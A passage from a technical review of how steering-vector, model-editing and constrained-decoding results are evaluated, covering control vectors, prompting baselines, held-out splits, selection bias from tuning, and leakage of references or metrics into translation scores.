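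The ranking was different for free-text replies. Human raters found that the DeepSeek vector raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without much change when the user was right. The Qwen vector, which had done better on answer scores, raised it by only 2 points. Nearly all these replies hit a 64-token limit, so longer replies might give different results.

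### Vectors for rival targets

A vector can outperform random and shuffled directions and still control something broader than its name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, test for this by comparing a vector with one built the same way for a rival target. Their targets are Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results.

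They gave three models moral dilemmas and asked for a decision and reasons, with or without a definition of one of the frameworks. The difference in activations between the two prompts at layer 20 of 32 is that framework's vector. They then steered the models on new dilemmas, and a separate language model scored how far each response applied each framework, from 0 to 1, with no credit for merely naming it.

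If $Y_K$ is the Kantian score, and $v_K$ and $v_U$ are the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, the specificity of the Kantian vector is

$$\mathrm{Spec}(K) = Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)$$

The utilitarian vector has the corresponding formula, and Xu and Sun report the average of the two. An invented example shows how this can differ from the usual comparison:

| Invented change in score | Kantian | Utilitarian |
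|---|---|---|
| Kantian vector | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Utilitarian vector | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| Random vector | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Kantian vector raises the score on its own target by 0.30 relative to no steering or a random vector, and by 0.02 relative to its rival. The average specificity also equals how much more each vector raises its own framework's score than the other framework's, averaged over the two vectors, which here is $(0.05 - 0.01)/2 = 0.02$.

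Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful difference. Their main test built vectors from the average difference, the main direction of variation or the weights of a classifier, and applied each at two strengths. The difference was below 1/12 for all six combinations in every model, and the highest upper confidence bound was 0.05. The three methods provide little independent confirmation, because their vectors had average cosines of at least 0.97 with the simple average.

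This null result is also partly due to weak steering. The largest strength was only a sixth to a half of the natural one, which is the average change in activations that the instruction itself causes. None of the vectors raised its own framework's score enough to count as useful on the new dilemmas. Later tests at full strength and above are more informative:

| Average specificity | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
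|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction defining the framework | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Average-difference vectors, main test | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Same recipe, natural strength | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Same recipe, twice natural strength | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Vectors from instructions that only name the framework | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic vectors, twice natural strength | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

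"Interchangeable" is a fair description of the main test but too strong for OLMo at higher strengths, although the 0.14 came with a loss of quality. Even there, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further. The vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone show that the test can detect specific steering when it exists. The cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.5, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for the two ethical frameworks.

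The scores are uncertain. When a second language model re-scored main-test results, they fell into the same categories, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first model's at only 0.22 to 0.34. No human raters checked either model's scores.

### Why a random direction misses what instructions share

An instruction to apply Kantian ethics includes both a request to use an ethical framework and the name of a specific one, and the activations reflect both. Xu and Sun found that the part common to the two vectors closely resembles the effect of an instruction to use an unnamed framework. It bears much less resemblance to the effect of adding unrelated text of the same length.

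Let $g$ be the effect of that general request on the Kantian score, and $f$ the effect of asking for Kantian ethics in particular. The Kantian vector's effect is $g + f$. Subtracting a random vector's effect leaves $g$ in the result, because a random vector contains no request. Subtracting the utilitarian vector's effect removes $g$ if the general request is equally strong in the utilitarian and Kantian vectors.

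If the Kantian vector carries the request more strongly than the utilitarian vector, its measured specificity will be too high and the utilitarian vector's too low. Averaging the two specificities cancels most of this error. For example, suppose the strengths differ by 0.2 and a request of strength 1 would add 0.5 to the Kantian score and 0.4 to the utilitarian score. The errors are then $+0.10$ and $-0.08$, which average to 0.01.

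The function vector for a different task served a similar purpose in the tests by Shih and colleagues.

### What each comparison removes

The choice of control depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

| Comparison vector | What subtracting its effect removes | What can remain besides the intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | Some of the effect of adding any vector | Unequal disturbance, general instruction effects |
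| Random, equal KL divergence | The typical effect of an equal disturbance on neutral text | General instruction effects |
| Shuffled pairs | Effects of the activations and the fitting procedure, and sometimes part of the target | Anything that consistently accompanies the positive label |
| Rival target | Effects that both targets' instructions share | Wording or letters that differ between the targets |

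When an answer letter always accompanies the target, only relabelling the options would reveal that a vector promotes the letter and not the target; none of these controls would. In the vectors that Gao and colleagues studied, C always accompanied "expected" and A always accompanied "taboo". A vector that only promoted C would beat random vectors and a competing vector for "taboo", which would promote A. It would also beat most shuffled vectors, because shuffling breaks the link with C.

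## Baselines given the same target, and targets kept out of construction

Comparing a steering vector with random, shuffled and rival vectors tests whether its content matters, but not whether a vector was needed. If a researcher wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, instructing it to do so may work just as well. A baseline given the same target measures how much of the gain comes from telling the model what is wanted. Researchers can also withhold part of the target from the method and measure how much of the gain remains.

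### Prompting against steering on 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they used 500 concepts, each a short description of a feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found there. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and the unsteered model supplied 72 ordinary responses. The steering and fine-tuning methods learned from these examples. For the prompting baseline, a language model turned the description into an instruction placed before the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated this baseline with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got nearly the same score on Gemma-2-9B (1.079 against 1.075).

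The test used ten general requests per concept. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), following the request ($I$) and fluency ($F$), which combine into

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The score is 0 if any of the three is 0, so a reply that only repeats the concept gets nothing.

| Score, from 0 to 2 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of four layers |
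|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a few weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means, similar to CAA | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

We earlier divided a gain into a part from the target and a part from the method. The method's part is negative for every steering method in the table, which means that asking the model for the concept works better than any of them.

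However, the methods do not receive exactly the same information. The prompt describes the concept in words, the difference in means comes from 144 texts, and the SAE method depends on an automatic label that may describe its feature badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts instead. With these labels, SAE steering scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. This training helps explain why prompting is strong, but anyone who can steer such a model can also prompt it.

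*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that concepts taken from SAE features are often very narrow and follow no systematic order, so an average over them is weak evidence about broad traits such as honesty.

### Steering methods that overtake prompting

Prompting no longer has the highest score on this benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method trains a direction $z$ together with a gate that sets its strength at each token:

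$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\, z$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. A-PSR, the version that acts at every layer, scores 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, A-PSR gets higher concept scores, but its answers are noticeably less relevant.

Their persona experiments are a cleaner test because the training data come from the baseline itself. The model answers questions under a prompt that asks for a trait such as sycophancy, and the steering methods learn from these replies. The researchers then compare the methods at the steering strength where steered replies are as coherent as prompted ones.

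| Trait score at equal coherence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

Both steering methods learned the target from replies to the same kind of prompts, so the target can't explain the large gap between them. A-PSR's small lead over prompting in the Llama models is less informative, because the researchers removed failed replies from A-PSR's training data but still counted failed replies when scoring prompting.

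A third test, on formatting instructions, shows how a comparison can give one method more information about the target than another. Prompting followed 85.7% of the instructions on Gemma-2-9B, and the best steering method without a prompt followed 71.9%. But 5 of the 12 instruction types contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that is included in the prompt but not in a single steering vector for "multiple sections". When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, an all-layer version of their method beat prompting on three of four models.

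The other recent method that outperforms prompting is FLAS, introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). A trained network takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activations in three small steps, each depending on the previous one's result. On concepts from its training set, FLAS scores 1.025 and 1.185 on the two Gemma models.

These leads depend on which unwanted changes the score includes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including A-PSR and FLAS, and averaged 11 measures of unwanted change, such as lost accuracy in mathematics. Any activation steering method that expressed the target more strongly than prompting also caused more unwanted change.

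The ranking also varies with the kind of target. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with using a one-line "You are …" prompt. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 out of 100 against 87.9) but much lower for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). A name in the prompt lets the model use what it learned about the person in training, while the vector carries only an average over the example replies. Even the small advantage on personality is doubtful, because steered replies across all categories scored 44.0 for relevance and prompted ones about 80.

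### Supplying the same fact without an editor

For model editing, the simplest baseline is to put the new fact in the prompt. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) credits an early version, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), to Zheng and colleagues (2023). IKE adds worked examples to the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some of these, called "copy" examples, as directly restating the target fact. In-context editing therefore explicitly gives the model the answer. On RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues used an even simpler version that put only the new fact before the question, and it scored better overall than the weight-editing methods they tested.

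In-context learning is a weaker baseline when the prompt contains a long list of facts. *EVEDIT* (2024), which edits descriptions of events into models, found that in-context learning did better when there were few edits. With 59 edits, in-context learning did worse than a method that fine-tunes the model on questions and answers about the events. An editor compared with an overfull prompt may therefore look better because of the prompt's length.

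Retrieval avoids the long list by fetching only the facts that seem relevant. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) stores each update as a question and answer, finds the stored questions most similar to a new one, and gives them to the model with their answers. The paper reports that retrieval "vastly outperforms" ROME, MEMIT, WISE and other specialised editors, although answering each question takes more computation. When the test question matches a stored one, the retrieved record contains the reference output word for word, so a high score shows mainly that the search worked. The comparison is still fair because the editors received the same answers, but the retrieval score is not evidence that the model could answer without the retrieved record.

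Plain fine-tuning on the new fact keeps the target and the change to the weights but drops the special editing procedure. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (2024) reports it next to ROME and MEMIT:

| Score (%) | ZsRE: edit prompt | ZsRE: paraphrase | ZsRE: locality | CounterFact: edit prompt | CounterFact: paraphrase | CounterFact: locality |
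|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.9 | 42.6 | 93.9 | 41.4 | 26.0 | 52.3 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 51.6 | 94.0 | 41.1 | 21.8 | 91.9 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 45.4 | 29.3 | 92.9 |

On CounterFact, ROME does no better than fine-tuning at producing the new answer, but it changes far fewer of the other answers. On ZsRE, it scores 6 points higher than fine-tuning on the edit prompt and 9 points higher on paraphrases, with no difference in locality. The advantage of the specialised methods therefore varies with the dataset, and the score on the edit prompt shows little of it. On QAEdit too, fine-tuning came within three points of ROME under realistic scoring with an instruction.

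### Editing a layer that does not seem to store the fact

The developers of an editing method usually report that it works and explain why. ROME's explanation is that a middle-layer MLP stores the fact and that causal tracing finds it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al.) tests this explanation by changing which layer is edited while keeping the target and the editing method the same.

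If the explanation were right, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact. Hase and colleagues found almost no such relationship. The layer number predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. In one variant of the task, the tracing result was somewhat related to success, but the layer number was still a much better predictor.

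They also point out that a successful edit at the traced layer does not by itself show that stronger tracing effects bring better edits, that the edit has to happen at that layer, or that no other layer would work better. Many earlier studies had treated such an edit as confirmation that they had found the right place.

An optimised vector in a middle layer can make a model output whole sentences, so an optimiser should be able to find a value that produces "Paris" at many layers, whether or not the model stores the original fact there. If so, the target and the optimiser are enough to explain success on the edit prompt.

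Causal tracing may still be correct about where the model recalls the old fact, because a new value written elsewhere in the model can override the recalled one. Given this result, successful editing no longer counts as evidence for the storage claim, which needs other evidence.

The same kind of comparison can test explanations of why steering works. A researcher who believes that layer 15 "represents honesty" could build vectors at other layers from the same examples and tune their strength just as carefully. If those vectors work equally well, the success of steering at layer 15 does not support the belief.

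### Prompts, paraphrases, answers, concepts and formats

A test described as "held out" may not withhold the target, because the term can refer to several parts of a test. A study may use entirely new questions even though the method was given every answer.

| Held out | Example | What this rules out | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New questions about a concept used to build the vector | Outputs stored for the construction questions | The concept and its answer format |
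| Paraphrases | A reworded version of the edit prompt | Dependence on the exact wording | The target string, which is still correct |
| Answers | "France" after an edit that supplied "Paris" | Repetition of a supplied string | A loose association with the target |
| Concepts | A trait used for neither training nor tuning | Parameters or settings fitted to that trait | A description supplied at test time, or a near-duplicate in training |
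| Answer formats | Relabelled options, or free text | A preference for one letter or row | Other features shared by the construction examples |

An ordinary steering vector cannot be tested on a held-out concept, because building it requires examples of that concept. Prompting can be tested this way because it needs only a description of the concept. FLAS and *HyperSteer* (2025) can be too. *HyperSteer* trains a network to produce a steering vector from a description.

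Jin and colleagues report all three on trained and held-out concepts, always with new requests. The held-out concepts were slightly easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The table therefore subtracts prompting's score on the same concepts.

| Lead over prompting | Gemma-2-2B, trained concepts | Gemma-2-2B, held-out | Gemma-2-9B, trained concepts | Gemma-2-9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
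| HyperSteer | +0.011 | −0.154 | +0.016 | −0.157 |
| FLAS | +0.294 | +0.253 | +0.110 | +0.022 |

HyperSteer matches prompting only on concepts from its training set, so a test with new requests but no new concepts would have missed the problem. FLAS keeps most of its lead on the smaller model but loses four-fifths of it on the larger one. The remaining lead of 0.022 may well be noise, because the 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller model is about ±0.046.

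Some held-out concepts may also closely resemble training concepts. FLAS trained on about 16,000 narrow concepts, and its held-out score overtook prompting's when the number of training concepts was between 1,900 and 5,500. This could mean the network learned to steer in general, or a larger training set was more likely to contain something similar to each test concept. Reporting scores by distance from the nearest training concept would help distinguish these explanations.

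New prompts can be harder or easier than a random split suggests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues built their interventions from English text and tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, they found that prompting kept all of its English improvement in the overall score and A-PSR kept 92%, while difference in means kept 46% and FLAS 43%. They trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of 16,000, which may have made it less robust.

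### Results that depend on the input and the model

An average over held-out prompts can still hide many failures. In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the effect of a CAA vector varies greatly between inputs, and that superficial biases, such as the preference for an answer letter described earlier, explain a substantial part of this variation. Some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and for some the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Vectors often still worked after reasonable prompt changes, such as a different system message, but not for several concepts.

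Their study is a reason to report the share of inputs that move the wrong way as well as the average. An average gain of 2 points, for example, could mean that every answer improved slightly, or that half gained 10 points while the other half lost 6. Leakage from a shared answer letter tends to produce the second pattern, because the vector helps when that letter is correct and hurts otherwise.

A method can also work on the model its developers used and on few others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of them, DoLa, changes decoding to make answers more factual. It turns an earlier layer's hidden state into token probabilities $q_P$, compares them with the final layer's $q_L$, and favours tokens with a high value of

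$$\log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so the correct answer should gain the most probability between the two.

DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that DoLa helps Llama 7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raising the share of questions where the model prefers the single correct answer from 26% to 32%. Across the ten models they tested with DoLa, this share rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three, with the largest fall in Qwen 2 72B (from 44% to 39%). They found that correct and incorrect answers gain probability at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to separate them.

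Part of the original gain came from the scoring. The developers had added up the log ratios as if they were log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. On a second TruthfulQA measure, the total probability that the model gives to the correct answers, Llama 7B's score had appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.64. When Da Silva and colleagues converted the values into proper probabilities, the score reached only 0.52.

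Da Silva and colleagues tested the other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation. Performance varied widely between models, and many showed no improvement even after a search over every layer.

### Choosing the best of many settings

Held-out prompts do not prevent leakage if the search for a layer and strength uses the scored questions. This can raise the score even if no answer enters the vector.

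Suppose steering changes which questions a model gets right but leaves its true accuracy at 60%. A researcher tries ten layers with four strengths each and scores all 40 settings on the same 50 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50}$, or 6.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the expected best score among $K$ settings with true accuracy $s$ on $n$ questions is roughly

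$$s + c_K\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $c_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 40 settings, $c_K$ is 2.16, and the best score averages about 75%. The unsteered model, scored once, averages 60%. The researcher would report a gain of 15 points from a vector that does nothing useful, and the same setting would fall back to 60% on new questions.

Real settings are less independent, because neighbouring layers give similar results. If the 40 settings were equivalent to ten independent ones, the best score would average just over 70%. Using more questions also reduces the error. With 500 questions, the best of 40 would average about 65%. The error also favours whichever method has more settings. A prompt tested in a single wording produces one score, while the steering vector's result is the best of 40, so a fair comparison would either fix the vector's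 settings beforehand or search over prompts too.

Ye and colleagues studied where to read activations and reported the best result from a grid of layers and strengths. They acknowledge that this may make their absolute scores too high. To check their results on separate questions, they split the questions at random five times, each time choosing all settings on one part and scoring the other. The table compares vectors read just before an answer with vectors averaged over completed answers.

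| Difference in success rate | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the grid | 0.217 | 0.313 | 0.305 |
| Settings chosen on separate questions | 0.198 | 0.287 | 0.281 |

The difference shrinks by only 8% or 9%, so tuning does not explain it. The success rates themselves could be inflated by more, because both kinds of vector went through the same search, so much of the inflation cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

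Yang, Jiang and colleagues also chose each method's strength on the full set of English test requests, and they acknowledge the same risk of inflated scores. The inflation is probably small because they picked one strength per method for all the concepts, so each candidate strength's score was an average over thousands of replies. Choosing a separate strength for each concept, based on that concept's ten replies, would have been much riskier.

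In AxBench, Wu and colleagues choose a strength for each concept using five of the ten requests, then score replies to the other five. Five replies are too few to choose reliably among 14 strengths, so the method may often run at a suboptimal strength. The score is still a fair estimate of what a user would get by following the same procedure.

Other researchers hold out concepts, layers or forums for testing, not just questions. Heyman and Vandeputte tuned their persona experiments on apathy and humour, then evaluated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their labelling method on one layer and seven Stack Exchange forums, then tested it on a second layer and four other forums. These designs also protect against tuning the method to the test concepts, which splitting only the questions does not prevent.

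FLAS has a partial safeguard because Jin and colleagues use one strength for every concept. However, they compared design choices on the held-out concepts, which could have influenced the final version. They still did not publish their highest score for the smaller model, reporting 1.015 from steering at layer 20 although layer 10 scored 1.044.

A method's failure is more convincing if the method was tuned on the test items. For each model, Da Silva and colleagues tried nine combinations of layers and threshold for DoLa and kept the one with the highest TruthfulQA score. DoLa still did not raise the score in eight of the ten models.

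## Guided decoding with reference words or with the evaluation metric

Choosing a layer using the scored questions leaks only a little information about the answers into the result. Guided decoding can leak much more, either because the required words are copied from the reference or because the guide is also the evaluation metric. Most evidence on both practices comes from machine translation, where a human translation of each test sentence serves as the reference.

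### Requiring words from the reference

Translation researchers have long scored systems with BLEU, the overlap score that Subramani and colleagues used for their steering vectors:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word runs that occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set and multiply the score by 100.

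*Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) presents a fast way to force chosen words into a translation. Its beam search groups partial translations by how many required words they contain and reserves part of the beam for each group. A translation cannot end until it contains all the required words.

One of their examples is a German sentence with the reference translation "One is said to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin". Without constraints, the model wrote "should have been" instead of "is said to have been". That output scores 64 by the formula above, counting the full stop as a word. When they required the phrase "is said to", the model reproduced the reference exactly, which scores 100.

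For their main test, they translated 2,737 English news sentences into German and drew the required words at random from each reference.

| Words required from the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| One word | 25.5 |
| Two separate words | 26.7 |
| Three separate words | 26.9 |
| Four separate words | 26.0 |
| One four-word phrase | 35.0 |

Only about 18% of the single words had appeared in the unconstrained translations, so most of them told the decoder something new.

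The phrase helps far more than four separate words because BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words as well as single words. Suppose a 22-word translation shares 12 words, 6 pairs, 3 triples and 2 runs of four with its reference, which gives a score of 22.3. Four more matching words, scattered through the sentence, raise the score to 23.9. If the four words form a phrase, they also add three pairs, two triples and a run of four, and the score rises to 33.3. These counts are invented and assume that the rest of the sentence stays the same, but the gains are close to the measured ones. The presence of the phrase alone could therefore explain nearly all of its effect.

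Post and Vilar rejected this explanation because the decoder puts the words in sensible places. They compared where each required phrase began in the output and in the reference, as a percentage of sentence length, and found a correlation of 0.82 between the two positions.

That is good evidence that the decoder doesn't raise the score just by inserting the words anywhere. But it doesn't show that the decoder could have gained those points without the reference, because someone still had to choose the words. The decoder can place a wrong word just as fluently. When Post and Vilar required "Hamburg" in the example above, the model wrote "member from Hamburg", which names the wrong city.

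A correlation of 0.82 is also less impressive when compared with the correlation for words a model chooses itself. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (Jon, Aires and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same correlation, measured for technical terms in English-to-Czech translation, was 0.95 without constraints and 0.81 when a similar decoder forced the terms in. The 0.95 figure presumably covers only terms that the model wrote unprompted, which are probably easier to place.

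In an appendix on failed experiments, Post and Vilar describe a more informative comparison. They used the same decoder but took the required phrases from parallel text instead of the reference. They extracted phrase translations, filtered out the unreliable ones, and made the decoder include the best one for each sentence, judged by length, statistical significance or probability. This did not help, and neither did a dictionary of names extracted from film subtitles, which was too noisy. The large gains had depended on knowing which words the human translator used.

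The model's probabilities support this reading. Forcing even one reference word into a translation lowered the translation's probability under the model, and forcing in more words lowered it further, while BLEU generally rose. The improvement came from information that the model lacked or gave little weight.

None of this undermines the paper's main claim that the algorithm handles many constraints without slowing down. Random reference words are a reasonable way to test that. They can also stand in for the few words a human translator might type to correct a draft, if a real translator would pick similar words.

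### Scoring the neighbours, or using a dictionary

A score for the whole sentence combines the supplied words with the rest of the translation. Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, therefore also report BLEU-C, which covers only the required phrase and a window of three words around it. They compare their decoder with a later version of Post and Vilar's algorithm, giving both the same phrases. Their decoder tries to place each phrase where the translation has reached the matching source words.

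| | BLEU, no required phrases | BLEU, older decoder | BLEU, new decoder | BLEU-C, older decoder | BLEU-C, new decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 32.9 | 38.5 | 38.6 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| English to French | 34.8 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| Romanian to English | 33.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| English to Hindi | 19.7 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| Japanese to English | 18.9 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

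The new decoder gains 2.9 to 5.7 BLEU points over unconstrained translation, but the older decoder gains only 0.1 or 0.2 points less when given the same phrases. Chatterjee and colleagues also skipped any phrase that ordinary decoding had translated correctly, so the reference supplied words only where the model had failed.

BLEU-C shows the difference in placement more clearly, with a gap of up to one point. The printed examples are consistent with this. In one, the older decoder found no better place for the required word "pusher" and ended the sentence with "before the law also pusher", while the new decoder put the word where it belonged. But BLEU-C still gives credit for the required phrase itself. A stricter measure would delete the phrase from both texts and score only the words around it.

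A more thorough remedy is to take the words from a source other than the reference. Jon and colleagues did this for Czech, where nouns and adjectives change their endings according to their role in the sentence. Their main method keeps beam search unchanged and trains the model to use terms appended to the source sentence.

They began with dictionary terms that they knew were in the reference. Supplying these terms in the exact form the reference used raised BLEU on news from 32.0 to 37.7. They warn that this gain may not carry over to real use, and treat it as a check that the model can follow constraints.

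For a realistic test, they took terms from a Czech government database of EU terminology and translated 6,585 sentences from the European Parliament. The database lists each term in one standard form. They compared a model trained with terms in their exact inflected forms to one trained with base forms, which has to work out the endings itself.

| BLEU | Trained on exact forms | Trained on base forms |
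|---|---|---|
| No term supplied | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Term as listed in the database | 36.6 | 38.9 |
| Term as inflected in the reference | 40.6 | 39.1 |

When given terms in the form the database lists, neither model does significantly better than the best result without terms. The first model gains 4 points when it also gets the correct endings from the reference, so even grammatical endings can leak useful information. Using beam search to force the listed forms into the output lowers BLEU from 36.4 to 32.3 in a model trained on less data.

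The terms could have been useful even without a BLEU gain. Jon and colleagues examined 100 outputs in which the base-form model seemed to have missed the required form. In 92 of them, both the term and the translation were correct, but the sentence structure differed from the reference. Chatterjee and colleagues did find a BLEU gain with terms from two public resources, but only 1.2 points each for the EU's IATE database and Wiktionary.

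Using a database also doesn't fully prevent leakage from the reference. Jon and colleagues kept only sentences whose reference contained the database's translation, so the supplied term was always the one the human translator had chosen. A smaller experiment, on 48 sentences that each contain a rare word, gives an idea of how much it helps to know the translator's choice. The dictionary lists 3.3 translations per rare word on average.

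| Term supplied | BLEU | Rare word translated correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 64.6 |
| Random choice from the dictionary | 22.6 | 83.3 |
| The reference's choice | 23.1 | 91.7 |

About two-thirds of each gain comes from the dictionary and one-third from knowing which entry the reference uses. This split is rough because the last step, from 83.3% to 91.7%, is a difference of only four sentences.

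### Letting a metric pick the translation

The other practice puts no reference words into the output. The model writes several candidate translations and a metric picks one. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the candidates serve as stand-in references for one another, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest average score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{C},\; y' \neq y} u(y, y')$$

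where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates and $u$ is the metric. The idea is that a translation that resembles many other plausible translations is a safe choice.

Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has shipped, and the seller replies in Chinese that it has not but can ship in the afternoon. The table shows three candidate translations of the reply with invented scores.

| Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
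|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not yet, it will ship this afternoon. | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2. Not in stock yet, it will ship this afternoon. | 0.7 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3. They have none in stock yet but can ship this afternoon. | 0.5 | 0.9 | – | 0.7 |

MBR picks the second candidate, although only the first is correct, because two of the three share the same mistake. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) gives a real example. With 128 candidates, MBR with each of two leading metrics picked a fluent but incorrect translation, which said the seller had run out of stock.

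A simpler procedure uses a quality estimation metric, which scores a translation against the source sentence without a reference. The decoder keeps the candidate with the best score.

### A leaked answer and a leaked criterion

MBR and quality estimation don't use the reference, so they cannot leak the correct translation of a sentence. But if a researcher scores the output with the same metric that selected it, the decoder has already used the evaluation criterion to favor the kind of sentence that the metric rewards.

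| | Leaked answer | Leaked criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What the decoder receives | Part of this item's reference | The rule that will score the output |
| Example | Required words from the reference | A metric that both picks and scores |
| Can a user supply it for a new input? | Usually not | Yes |
| Does the gain appear on new items? | Only if their references leak too | Yes |
| What exposes it | Words from another source | Human ratings or an unrelated metric |

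The distinction between these two kinds of guidance matters most for held-out tests. A decoder that depends on reference words loses its advantage when it isn't given any, just as an edited model loses the help of teacher forcing when it generates text for a user. A decoder guided by the evaluation metric will get the same inflated score on new sentences, because the metric is available for those too, but the high score may not reflect better translations.

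A program that uses the evaluation metric to pick the candidate closest to the real reference leaks both the metric and the reference. Researchers can use its score as an upper limit on how well those candidates can score, but not as an estimate of the results users should expect.

### Why switching to another metric may not help

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for the use of the same or related metrics for tuning and evaluation. They translated English into Chinese with Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, and ran MBR over 20 candidates. Two of their metrics, COMET and BLEURT, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations.

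| How the decoder chose | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 44.34 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raises COMET by more than a point and lowers BLEU by more than four points. A COMET gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new translations over 90% of the time, but here it is weak evidence because COMET was also used to choose them. The drop in BLEU is not conclusive either, because BLEU gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

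Some simple statistics show why. Suppose a metric's score for a candidate is its true quality plus an independent error, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The candidate with the highest score tends to have both high quality and a lucky error. If both are normally distributed, the real improvement, as a share of the improvement in the metric, is

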